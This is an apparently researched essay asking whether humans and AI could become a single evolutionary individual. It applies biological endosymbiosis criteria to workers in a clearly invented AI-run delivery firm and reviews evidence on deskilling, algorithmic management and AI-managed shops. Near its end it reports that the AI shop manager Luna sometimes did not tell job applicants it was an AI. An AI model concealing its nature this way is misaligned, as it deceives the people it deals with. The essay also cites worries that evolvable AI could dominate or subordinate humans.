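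Something like this already happens when parents give their children old phones with the apps and accounts still on them. Rainey also considers whether the argument would apply to any useful object, such as a hammer. Hammers affect survival and their designs change over time, but they can hardly learn from or respond to their users. AI can do both, so Rainey expects people and AI to adapt to each other much faster.

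Selection on these pairs would require differences between devices to last from one generation to the next. If a company regularly updated every device to the same new model, those differences could disappear. The child would then be more like a coral that picks up its algae from the sea than a cell that inherits its mitochondria.

Selection through differences in how many children people have would also be slow. Suppose half of all parents have one kind of AI assistant and raise an average of 2.2 children, while the other half have another kind and raise 2.0. If every child inherits the parents' kind, the first kind's share of the population rises from 50% to about 52% in one generation and to 72% in ten. Ten generations take nearly 300 years, and a 10% reproductive advantage is already very large. People could come to depend on AI much sooner through habit, education or work, but that would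 not require selection to act on people and AI as a unit.

Rainey worries about who would control the inheritance. The law that created the new individual would give a state or religious group the opportunity to alter the algorithms to promote its own goals before children received them.

### Three routes, two of which lead to offspring

Rainey and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier made a broader argument in a 2025 opinion article, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Its opening, which Bownds (2025) reposted, describes a global AI system that does not replicate but learns from people and influences them in return. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what Rainey and Hochberg regard as early signs. AI already influences whom people choose as partners, their careers and their access to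 education, and people who rely on it for memory and decisions may find it hard to do without.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, examines more closely whether such a system could become part of an individual. "Autogenic" refers to a component that originates within a lineage instead of joining from outside, as the ancestor of mitochondria did. Lineages produce new things all the time, but these rarely lead to a new individual. A duplicated gene remains part of the organism, and tools and language remain part of human culture. Transmissible cancers go to the other extreme. Tumour cells in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish have escaped the animals they arose in and now spread as separate lineages. For a transition, the new component would instead have to become part of how its makers reproduce. Rainey describes three routes by which AI might come close to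 this or achieve it:

- **Persistent AI.** A system lasts for a long time and changes through retraining. It influences how people live and perhaps which of them have children, but it has no offspring.
- **Replicating AI.** AI systems copy themselves with variations and evolve as lineages of their own. Some then form lasting partnerships with people.
- **Inherited AI.** Parents pass their AI systems on to their children, as in the 2023 proposal.

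Persistent AI can change the course of human evolution without producing a new individual. Retraining can preserve improvements, but it modifies the existing system rather than creating a population of human-AI composites that leave offspring. Even if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system, the composite itself would not reproduce. Rainey calls this a boundary case. The other two routes could produce composites that do reproduce.

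According to Rainey, today's large language models broadly fit the description of persistent AI. On this account, they could affect human evolution but lack the kind of reproduction that a transition requires. *Cognition spaces* (2026) also raises the possibility that a person and an AI could become a unit of selection, partly because language models now recombine ideas on a large scale. But ideas can spread between unrelated people, so the evolution of ideas need not tie anyone's descendants to a particular AI.

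A separate dispute concerns AI that replicates. In an abstract posted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In a statement from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, they call for complete human control over AI reproduction. Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI might otherwise replace or dominate people. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that, in the methods developers use, people still set the benchmarks and control reproduction, so those methods amount to domestication.

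Neither outcome would make humans and AI a single evolutionary individual. A breeder who decides which AI systems to copy remains separate from them, as a farmer does from a field of wheat. An AI lineage that replaced people would be a competitor, as a transmissible cancer is to a dog. Rainey's second route also requires the success of particular people and particular AI lineages to become linked over generations. Rainey expects conflicts of interest along the way, and ways of policing them would have to evolve or be designed.

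### Firms that could have offspring

Rainey's 2026 paper also suggests that businesses could provide a scaffold. Firms differ and compete, but they do not ordinarily have offspring. A new firm has to build its own routines and train its own staff. AI could make this much easier if it held an existing firm's accumulated knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions. Someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit people and organise them in much the same way.

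The new firm would then resemble its parent, and its differences from other firms could affect whether it had descendants. Competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that most reliably produced successful copies. Rainey expects that these firms would tend to select, train and keep people who followed the AI's routines and decisions.

Schönfeldt, at the University of Vienna, develops this idea in a short 2026 conference abstract, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. Schönfeldt imagines firms in which people and AI agents work as colleagues. The agents copy themselves to start a new firm, which hires and trains people where it needs them. If these firms outcompete those staffed only by people, their members gain something they could not get outside, and a stronger division of labour makes them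 more dependent on one another. Schönfeldt concludes that this could start a major evolutionary transition even if nobody intends it.

The abstract describes these results as preliminary. They come from a theoretical comparison with biological cases, and the paper does not examine any actual firm. Nor is the paper independent support for Rainey, because Rainey thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about business structures and Schönfeldt cites Rainey on how transitions work.

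The larger difficulty is that a firm could reproduce without its workers reproducing as part of it. A new firm would inherit its parent's AI but recruit its workers from the general population, much as each legume seedling acquires its rhizobia from the soil, and the workers' children could work anywhere. A lineage of firms might well evolve, and a firm might pass on a tendency to hire certain people and train them in certain ways. But nearly everything a new firm inherited would be in its AI and organisation. The firm would then be a new evolutionary individual that needs people, but the people and the AI would not share a line of descent.

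It is also unclear when copying a firm would count as reproduction. If a company used the same AI to open 100 branches and kept control of them all, that would be more like growth than reproduction. Selection could act on the branches as offspring only if they were independent enough to vary, fail and found new firms separately.

### Who would take the mitochondrion's place

Rainey warns that the partner that starts a transition may not end up controlling the new individual. In the eukaryotic cell, the host gave rise to the nucleus, which came to control the mitochondrion. If people and AI formed an individual, selection would favour whatever arrangement worked best for the whole, even though people had built the AI. People could end up in an "essential but subordinate role", like mitochondria.

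Rainey and Hochberg sketch a future in which people would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes people in this case as subcomponents of an entity coordinated by AI, and adds that Rainey and Hochberg think the effects are hard to predict and want societies to preserve human agency. Hochberg is less alarmed than the comparison with mitochondria might suggest, noting in the Max Planck Institute's release that many evolutionary transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That may be true of the resulting organisms, but it would not reassure people who value their autonomy.

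Gruber defines the host as the partner that keeps its life cycle, which changes the answer in some of these cases. If children inherited AI from their parents, the pair would still reproduce through human pregnancy and birth, so the human would be the host and the AI the organelle, even if the AI made most of the decisions. In a copyable firm, copying the AI would drive the life cycle, so people would have the weaker claim to be the host. But Rainey's warning is about control, and a host in Gruber's sense could have very little control.

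### McShea's reasons for doubt

The journal issue that contained Rainey's 2023 paper ended with McShea's *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (2023). Carmel, Shavit and colleagues explain in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023) that they put McShea's paper last because the field was still largely speculative. McShea compares human societies with eukaryotic cells, many-celled organisms and animal colonies. Rainey cites the paper and agrees that a beehive-like human society is improbable. McShea does not discuss partnerships with AI, but the paper's reasons can also be applied to Rainey's proposals.

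One reason is that people have too many connections outside any one group. For selection to act on a group, its members must be better connected with one another than with everyone else. A cell's parts sit within it, but a person may belong to a family, a workplace, a tennis club and a school board, each with different members. McShea points out that command does not remove this difficulty, because a captain commands sergeants without containing them. An AI that directs workers does not contain them either. The inherited device comes closer to meeting the condition because it belongs to one person, unless that person also uses many other systems or the device depends on a model that millions share.

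McShea's next reason is that societies mostly persist or grow, and seldom reproduce. A stand of aspen can beat its neighbours by spreading across a hillside, and a single-celled organism can outlast its competitors by forming a cyst. Selection can favour growth and persistence, but it builds complex adaptations mainly through reproduction, because many offspring expose different variants to selection at the same time. Persistent AI has this weakness. The copyable firm is meant to overcome it, and if such firms had many independent offspring, the objection would be much weaker.

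Even if people could no longer live without the larger system, that alone would not make it an evolutionary individual. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* makes this point about societies in general. People now depend on technologies and institutions that no small group could recreate, but that doesn't give a society offspring. The early signs that Rainey and Hochberg list are mostly signs of influence and dependence, so they are weak evidence that a transition has begun.

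McShea also argues that people do not commit to a role the way parts of an individual do. A liver cell never becomes a nerve cell, and many ants have bodies suited to one job for life. People specialise too, but a firefighter can become a pianist. The most important specialisation in other transitions is reproductive. Bryozoans, which are small colonial sea animals, have some members that specialise in reproduction and others that specialise in feeding or defence, while corals have no such specialists. Human societies have no caste that does all the reproducing. In a pair made up of a person and an inherited AI, reproduction would be fully specialised because only the person could have children. The objection is therefore weaker for such pairs than for societies or firms.

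The last reason concerns what McShea calls a complexity drain, the tendency of components to lose parts they no longer need when selection acts on the larger individual. Mitochondria lost genes, some worker insects lost their ovaries, and cells in plants and animals have fewer internal structures than free-living single-celled organisms. Human brains may have shrunk over the past few thousand years, but McShea considers the evidence inconclusive and notes that people can still survive alone in the wild. McShea would count lost behaviours as well as lost anatomy, so a decline in skills among AI users might be relevant. But a lost skill, unlike a lost mitochondrial gene, can return when a child learns it.

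McShea admits that much of this is impressionistic and calls for measurements of how people are connected, how often societies reproduce and how permanently people specialise. He also leaves open the possibility that people could become parts of a social individual by a different route, without the usual signs, which limits what the four reasons can rule out. Human-AI individuals might not resemble beehives, but under Rainey's argument they would still have to reproduce and pass on their traits, because that requirement comes from natural selection rather than from any particular example.

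A more direct response to Rainey and Hochberg came in September 2026. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, accepts their question as useful and also asks whether a human-AI composite would think as one. Shi describes five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to sharing memories that both partners can update and use across many activities. Shi considers support for a person's own thinking common today but finds no case at the highest level. Even someone who can't get around without a navigation system is using something external. Shi also argues that a collective can be an evolutionary individual without being a cognitive one, since many biological collectives are units of selection but have no mind. A firm could therefore evolve as a unit while the people in it went on thinking separately.

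## How the biological criteria translate to people in AI-run systems

People could become components of an AI-run system even if humans and AI never form a new evolutionary individual. An AI-run system is an organisation in which AI makes most daily decisions, including those about people's work. A component is a part of a whole that governs how the part works and whether the part continues.

According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey thinks evolutionary theory can help distinguish tools from partners, and partners from components of a larger individual. Zybailov, Kosovsky and colleagues suggest in *Evolutionary Perspectives on Human-Artificial Intelligence Convergence* (2024) that people and AI might integrate through endosymbiosis or domestication, but they give no test for either. The criteria for organelles are more exact, but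 biologists wrote them for bacteria, so applying them to employees requires some choices.

### Four questions about a worker

In this comparison, the firm is the host cell and the worker is the endosymbiont. The worker's skills correspond to genes, and the system's instructions correspond to imported proteins. Wages, tools, maps and anything else any employer could provide correspond to nutrients.

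When applied to people, the test for import with dependence is whether a person has lost an ability that the system now supplies. The equivalent of trying to grow an endosymbiont outside its host is to switch off the AI's instructions, provide every ordinary tool and see how much of the job the person can still do. The test should also allow time to practise, because people can often relearn a skill in a way that a bacterium cannot recover a lost gene. A new employee may never have had the skill, so the best comparison is with people who do the same job elsewhere without AI.

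The counterpart of gene transfer is know-how moving from the workers into the system and returning to them as instructions. An investigator could list what the job requires, ask who knows each item and trace how the system learned it. But an AI might learn a job from maps and sensors instead of from the staff, much as the nitroplast seems to import proteins without having transferred any genes. Under Nowack's criterion, the source of the know-how would not matter. A driver who teaches the AI a short cut also still knows it, so the system can copy know-how without the workers losing it.

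The equivalent of controlling division is deciding who joins, what training they get and who replaces them. The firm's records should show how many of these decisions a human made rather than the system. A manager who approves every recommendation within two seconds should not count as having made the decisions. The analogy is looser here because division produces a new bacterium, while hiring brings in a person who already exists.

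Shared descent is the hardest criterion to translate. Taken literally, it requires people to reproduce only as part of the firm, which no worker could do. A more useful test is whether a person's future depends on this one system. An investigator could estimate how many employees would find similar work within a fixed time if the firm dismissed them.

### An invented delivery firm

In this invented example, a delivery firm employs 200 drivers, and an AI plans their routes and hours and handles nearly all the hiring and dismissals. The drivers each deliver 130 parcels a day, compared with 100 at similar firms without AI. As an experiment, the firm switches off the AI for four weeks but lets the drivers keep their vans, phones, street maps and lists of addresses.

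On the first day they deliver an average of 40 parcels. By the end of the four weeks the average is 90, but 16 drivers still deliver fewer than 50. Before the experiment, investigators listed 500 things the job requires someone to know, such as which gate locks at six and which customers cannot manage stairs. The AI alone knew 350 of them. It had learned 200 of these from drivers who later forgot them or left, and the other 150 from maps, traffic data and customers' messages.

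| What the investigators measured | Invented result | Biological criterion | Would the drivers count as components? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered without the AI, compared with drivers elsewhere | 40% on the first day, 90% after four weeks | Import with dependence | At first, but most would not after practice |
| Know-how that only the system has | 350 of 500 items, 200 of them learned from staff | Gene transfer | Yes |
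| Staffing decisions made without a human | 114 of 120 in a year | Control of division | Yes |
| Drivers who could find similar work within three months | 170 of 200 | Shared descent, in the weaker form | Most would not |

The drop on the first day could come from missing information as well as lost ability. Suppose that drivers with a printout of the 350 items would have delivered 75 parcels instead of 40. The printout would then have cut their shortfall against ordinary drivers by more than half, from 60 parcels to 25. Information that anyone can print and hand over is more like a nutrient than an imported protein. A driver who has the printout and still cannot plan a route has lost an ability, which is harder to replace.

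Cavalier-Smith and Lee's criterion could classify the drivers as components, because know-how has moved into the system and comes back as instructions. Nowack's would exclude most of them once they had practised. On the graded view, the firm scores high for know-how and control but low for lasting dependence, so it would be hard to rank against a firm where people made the staffing decisions but the drivers never recovered their skills.

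Whether people can leave depends on other employers as well as on the firm. If the main competitor closed and the number of drivers who could find similar work fell from 170 to 40, another 130 would become components by this test, although they were driving exactly as before. Gruber's concern about the future replacement of insect endosymbionts leads to the same awkward result. If most of the available jobs were at firms run by the same AI, drivers could change employers and still be directed by the same system.

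Even a free choice to stay may not show how much a person benefits from the system. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which a free-living organism must spend resources avoiding capture by a host. If this takes enough resources, the organism reproduces faster inside the host than outside, though it would do best in a world without the host. Similarly, a driver might be better off staying with an AI-run firm because such firms have pushed down wages everywhere else. Comparing life inside the firm with life outside would then make the firm look more beneficial than it is.

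Firm-wide results also hide differences between people. Suppose five of the 16 drivers who did not regain their skills are among the 30 who could not find other work. Only those five depend on the firm in both ways, but the AI controls staffing for all 200. The number of components could therefore range from five to 200, depending on the criterion.

### A clerk, a farm animal and a patient

A good test should exclude familiar cases in which nobody has become a component in any new or troubling sense, such as a clerk in a tax office that uses no AI. The office's files and rules contain far more know-how than the clerk does, and much of it reaches the clerk as forms and instructions. A personnel department decides who joins, who gets training and who takes over an empty desk. The clerk would therefore count as a component under both the know-how and staffing tests. People control the office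 as a whole, but that does not make the clerk any less a part of it.

If we accept this result and say that people have long been components of organisations, the test cannot detect anything that AI has changed. Carmel and colleagues describe a more radical proposal that has the same problem. Andersson and Czárán think that closed groups of humans, each with its own culture, formed higher-level organisms more than half a million years ago.

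Domesticated animals are another problem for the staffing test. Farmers decide which of their animals breed, yet many of these species can survive without people, as Gruber's example of feral populations shows. Oborník adds that losing domesticated species would threaten human populations more than it would threaten any one person. Similarly, the delivery firm might go bankrupt without its AI even though each of its drivers could work elsewhere.

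Pacemaker patients show why dependence alone is not enough to establish that a person has become a component of a system. Doctors can test for dependence by turning the device down and watching the heart. *Prognosis of pacing-dependent patients with cardiovascular implantable electronic devices* (Grimm, Erdmann and colleagues, 2024) counted patients as dependent if their hearts did not beat at least 30 times a minute on their own. Of 786 patients with pacemakers or implanted defibrillators, 130 (17%) were dependent. Among the 244 who had received a device because of a serious block in the heart's electrical signals, 95 were dependent.

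Patients who did not depend on their pacing devices still had their hearts paced 36% of the time on average. Frequent use is therefore a poor measure of dependence, and the same is probably true of AI. A driver who consults the system at every junction may be able to manage without it, while another may use it only once a day but be unable to do that task alone.

The result also depends on how doctors do the test. *Pacemaker Dependency after Cardiac Surgery*, a systematic review, found that six of eight studies turned the device down, but they used different heart rates and watched for anywhere from 10 to 30 seconds. A test of workers also needs a threshold and a time limit, and investigators should set both before they see the results. Seconds are the right scale for a heart because the patient may not survive a longer pause. For a driver, a reasonable limit might be how long savings or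 a notice period would last.

Dependence alone cannot show which side is the part. Some patients would be in serious danger without their pacemakers, but nobody considers those patients parts of their pacemakers. The same is true of Oborník's patient who needs a protein from outside. *Position* (2026) argues for the reverse relationship, in which sustained use of AI extends the boundary of a person's self until the AI becomes part of it. To tell whether the person or the AI is the part, we have to ask whose goals the arrangement serves and who can remove whom. A pacemaker serves the patient's survival. In the invented firm, the AI can dismiss drivers, who have no power to remove it.

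Of the four tests, only the one about leaving excludes the clerk, the animal and the patient. But by itself, it would include a self-directed craftsman who lived in a town with one employer. Biologists have had the same difficulty with single criteria. Gruber reports that Sitte considered coevolution, life inside the host, mutual need and horizontal gene transfer, and found none of them sufficient on its own.

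A better test would be strict, requiring that the person cannot do the work even after a fair chance to practise, that the system decides whether the person continues, and that the person has nowhere else to go. In the invented firm, the five drivers who could neither regain their skills nor find other work would qualify. So might someone who had trained only in one AI's methods and whose home and right to stay in the country depended on the job.

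### What Shi's levels add

These tests concern what people can do and whether they can leave. Researchers can also study the information that passes between a person and an AI. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) describes a hypothetical person who can either investigate the world directly or ask an AI, which is easier but less reliable. The more the person asks the AI, the worse they become at investigating, so they ask it more. Eventually the person relies on the AI for answers, while the AI relies on the person for information about the world.

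Hu-Bolz and Stovold modelled this as a game and found that the simulated person and AI could form a single individual, meaning a system that carries information from its past into its future. They chose the strength of the connections themselves, setting the machine's influence on the user at 6 in one version and 0.1 in another. The simulation can illustrate what close coupling would look like, but it cannot show how closely real people are coupled to AI. A person and an AI might also exchange a great deal of information while the person remained free to stop.

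Shi asks for more than an exchange of information. Shi's criterion concerns representations, which are things in a mind or machine that stand for something else, such as a driver's memory of a delivery. The five levels are:

1. **Instrumental use.** The person could stop using the AI without reorganising their usual ways of thinking.
2. **Cognitive scaffolding.** The AI reliably finds or arranges information, but the person sets the goals and judges the results.
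3. **Recurrent functional coupling.** The person and the AI develop a lasting routine in which each one's next step regularly depends on the other's.
4. **Partial informational integration.** Shared records and feedback make later decisions depend on their history together, and each can correct some of the other's mistakes.
5. **Constitutive cognitive integration.** The person and the AI jointly maintain representations of events, use them in many kinds of thinking, revise them and relate them to the person's goals and values.

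Shi thinks the third level is emerging and the fourth is possible in some AI agents and workflows. The levels need not occur in order. For example, someone might rely heavily on an AI's information and have little control over how it is used.

Suppose a driver tells the AI that a customer is deaf, and the AI then allows more time for that delivery. If the AI's later reminders change how the driver remembers the customer, and the driver's corrections change the AI's record, information is affecting both the driver and the AI. To reach the highest level, the shared memory would also have to last and influence other activities, such as how the driver plans a day or talks to other customers. Shi proposes looking for measurable changes in what people later recall or infer. Experimenters could test for these by comparing drivers who received reminders with drivers who did not.

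The drivers in the invented firm would probably be at the third level of Shi's scale, or the fourth if the AI learned from their corrections. An AI that gave orders and ignored all corrections would control the drivers more completely but score as less integrated with them. A self-employed historian who had built up years of shared notes with an AI might reach a high level and still be free to work without it. The biological tests would not detect the effect on the historian's memory and judgement.

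That effect can matter even if the person has lost no skill. Shi warns that a mistake in a lasting record could influence what the AI retrieves later, what the person decides and even how people describe themselves. But Shi's highest level requires the shared representations to serve the human's goals, so people completely subordinated to an AI could not reach it. The scale can help show whether a person and an AI think together, but its top level does not mark the point at which people become components.

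### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike bacteria, drivers can consider their situation and refuse to cooperate by striking, quitting, complaining to a court or deliberately following a bad instruction exactly. A firm that expects refusal may have to offer better terms, although the ability to refuse is of little use to someone who would lose their home by using it. Drivers can also learn the results of a withdrawal experiment and start practising their old skills, so a test of people can change what it measures.

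People also have roles outside work, so even the five most dependent drivers would be components only in their working lives, unless the same system also controlled their housing, friendships and education.

Employees' children grow up outside the firm and can learn skills that their parents have lost. But if every employer taught only the AI's methods, people could stop passing on a skill, and children who were still able to learn it might have nobody to teach them. This could become more likely if firms copied themselves and trained their own recruits, as Schönfeldt imagines.

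Biological integration also usually takes far longer than AI has been directing people's work. The *Paulinella* chromatophore has had about 100 million years to become part of its host. But dependence can begin much sooner than full integration. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues recount an experiment by Jeon in which bacteria infected a laboratory population of amoebae and at first slowed their growth and killed some of them. After five years the infected amoebae grew normally. When Jeon exchanged nuclei between these amoebae and their ancestors, the nuclei from the infected amoebae could no longer survive without the bacteria.

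In this case, the host had come to depend on its endosymbiont, the reverse of the dependence that Nowack requires. Five years is also many generations for an amoeba but only part of one for a person. People can become dependent without evolving, though, because they can lose a skill by not using it. Workers could therefore become dependent on AI even without time to evolve, and many of them could probably recover because the dependence would not have evolved.

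### Being a component and having rights

When an endosymbiont becomes an organelle, biologists may stop giving it a separate species name. But a person who meets a test for being a component, such as the driver, is still human, still has interests and is still a person in law. The biological criteria describe how parts work, depend on one another and reproduce, and don't address what anyone owes to a part.

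A person can fail these tests and still be treated badly. Enslaved people could generally live and work without their owners, so a test of dependence would not have classed them as components, yet the law treated them as property. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) uses slavery to argue that no reward can compensate for a loss of autonomy. Slave owners in the American South claimed that some slaves were happy and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. One can reject that defence without deciding whether the slaves depended on their owners, because the objection is that one person had power over another.

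Dependence need not be harmful, either. Many patients are much better off depending on a device than being without one. In the study by Grimm and colleagues, 48% of patients who depended on their pacemakers died during follow-up, compared with 37% of the others, but the researchers found no clear link between dependence and death after accounting for age and other illnesses.

The law can also treat equally dependent people differently. According to *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy*, expert statements in the United States accept that doctors may switch off an implanted heart device even if the patient is not dying. European specialists agree less about pacemakers. German law has not settled the question, even though a patient's heart would respond to the same test in the same way in Germany and the United States.

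Control does matter when deciding who is responsible. Shi argues that people and institutions should remain accountable for what AI systems do unless there is independent evidence that the systems have the control and moral competence that responsibility requires. If the delivery firm's AI wrongly dismissed a driver, the driver should be able to hold the company responsible. A driver who could not question an unsafe route might deserve less blame for following it, but would have just as strong a claim to protection from the danger.

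## What is observed when AI directs people's work

Nobody appears to have run the invented delivery firm's experiment in a real workplace, switching off an AI manager for weeks and measuring what its staff could still do. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is scattered. Researchers have tested doctors, students and programmers who used AI as an aid and then worked alone. A few small businesses have let AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks by themselves, hire and instruct staff. Delivery and taxi apps also direct the work of millions of people, though these apps may run on much simpler software.

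### Whether people lose abilities and regain them

The best-known study of skill loss concerns colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres in the three months before and after they began using such software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the study counted only the 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without it. The share of these in which the doctor found an adenoma fell by six percentage points after the centres introduced the software, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

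The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed over those months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination also did not fall significantly, though it would be expected to if the doctors had become less skilled.

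In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether any loss lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports on 13 doctors who worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted in how many of 5,013 colonoscopies the doctor found a polyp (any such growth) at least 5 millimetres across.

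| Doctors | Measure | Before the software | Using the software | Without it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | Found an adenoma | 28.4% | Not counted | 22.4%, while still using it on other patients |
| Norwegian, experienced | Found a polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after it was gone |
| Norwegian, less experienced | Found a polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after it was gone |

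Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may be temporary, because they were still using the software on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work. A plausible mechanism for the decline is that doctors' eyes move around the screen less when the software is on, as another study found.

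The trial can't show that the doctors regained a lost ability, because it never tested them without the software during the middle phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it and had no lost ability to regain.

The trial makes a large, lasting loss unlikely for experienced doctors. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment for other factors. Among the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp were about 7% lower at the end than at the start, and the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than 24%. This comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things. The evidence for the less experienced doctors is weaker. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

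Learning with the software may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with it later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily have produced this result.

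Experiments with chatbots and similar systems have better designs but cover much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu (2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results at first, but once it was removed they did worse and were more likely to give up. Brief help is unlikely to have erased anything they knew. Liu's explanation is that people come to expect immediate answers, which would reduce their willingness to keep trying more than their ability.

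Other studies suggest that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 programmers. Those who had AI help did not work significantly faster, and they understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it, especially if they used the help passively. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study of school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, in which unrestricted AI help improved pupils' practice results but lowered their later results without AI. A version designed to guide pupils largely removed the harm, so the effect depends partly on how the AI helps.

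For the test of import with dependence, this is good evidence that unaided performance can drop but weak evidence that people become dependent. The test allows time to practise, and none of these experiments shows people who still could not do the work after practising. The failure to learn may matter more in the long run, because someone who never had a skill cannot recover it with a few weeks of practice. All of these systems also assisted people without managing them, as when the colonoscopy software marks a spot on a screen and the doctor decides what to do about it.

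### Know-how collected from workers

Companies are paying for recordings of ordinary work. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app, known for supplying line cooks, that pays people to wear a camera while they do chores. Robot makers buy the footage because robots can't learn hand movements from the internet. In offices, Skan AI has raised $63 million to watch how staff work and build agents that copy them, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

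Professionals also teach AI systems directly. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that trains the systems behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These workers include writers short of work, company employees facing layoffs and people who recently finished advanced degrees.

These cases are strong evidence that know-how moves from workers into systems, but they don't show that it returns to workers as instructions. Skan AI's agents are meant to do the office work themselves, and a robot that has learned to wash dishes can do so without instructing a person. The closest biological parallel is the transferred proline gene in *Angomonas*, whose product does not go back to the bacterium. A worker whose know-how is transferred without returning as instructions is more likely to be replaced than to become a component.

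To complete the test, an investigator would have to trace a particular technique, such as a cook's way of timing several orders, from a recording of one worker to the instructions a system gives another. Companies that both record their staff and direct them with software would be the best places to look.

### Hiring, pay and dismissal by app

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, and companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The practice began in food delivery and taxi services and has spread to cleaning, care work and translation. Workers can lose their income overnight when an app closes their account.

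This is strong evidence of control over staffing, but much of it may have little to do with recent AI. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) gives the definition of algorithmic management used by the OECD, which covers any software, including AI, that fully or partly automates managers' work of assigning tasks, monitoring people and evaluating them. A simple rule that offers each order to the nearest courier would qualify. So would a rule that blocks anyone whose rating falls below 4.6 out of 5, which could end a person's job without using AI.

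Gilman (2025) reports in *Your manager might be asking AI* that human managers have also begun to consult AI about whether to fire people. In these cases a person formally makes the decision, so the staffing test depends on how often managers reject the advice.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which governments adopted in October 2024, limits automated control of workers. According to the Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers have the right to be informed about the automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The Directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

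The Directive also changes who counts as an employee. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a blog post on the law, explains that if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. This resembles the staffing test, since both depend on who controls the work, but under the Directive the result determines what rights the worker has.

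Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. About half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation. Stawiska (2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*) put the final number at four. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, and Hungary was not among them, according to a Hungarian report (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). In Germany, the chamber that represents the federal states had recently called on the government to produce a draft bill, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026, *Employees without Employers*). Unions warn that some countries plan to use the change to weaken their existing labour laws.

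Even full compliance would not settle the staffing test, because human reviewers might approve nearly everything the software recommends. To find out who is in control, a regulator would need to know how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overturn the software's recommendations.

### Businesses that AI agents manage

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has gone further by putting agents in charge of whole businesses. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and a three-year lease in San Francisco, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants it was an AI.

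The company also has a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona placed hiring advertisements and obtained permits, and that it sends the baristas instructions through Slack.

A dismissal at Andon Labs' San Francisco shop in August 2026 suggests that humans still take part in decisions at the company's AI-run businesses. Lukas Petersson, one of its founders, has described them as businesses without human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). One employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI running the shop, had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it, and took no action on the contract until someone at Andon Labs told it to check its policy and assess the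 employee. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to a dismissal only after a human told it that the employee had already received warnings. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

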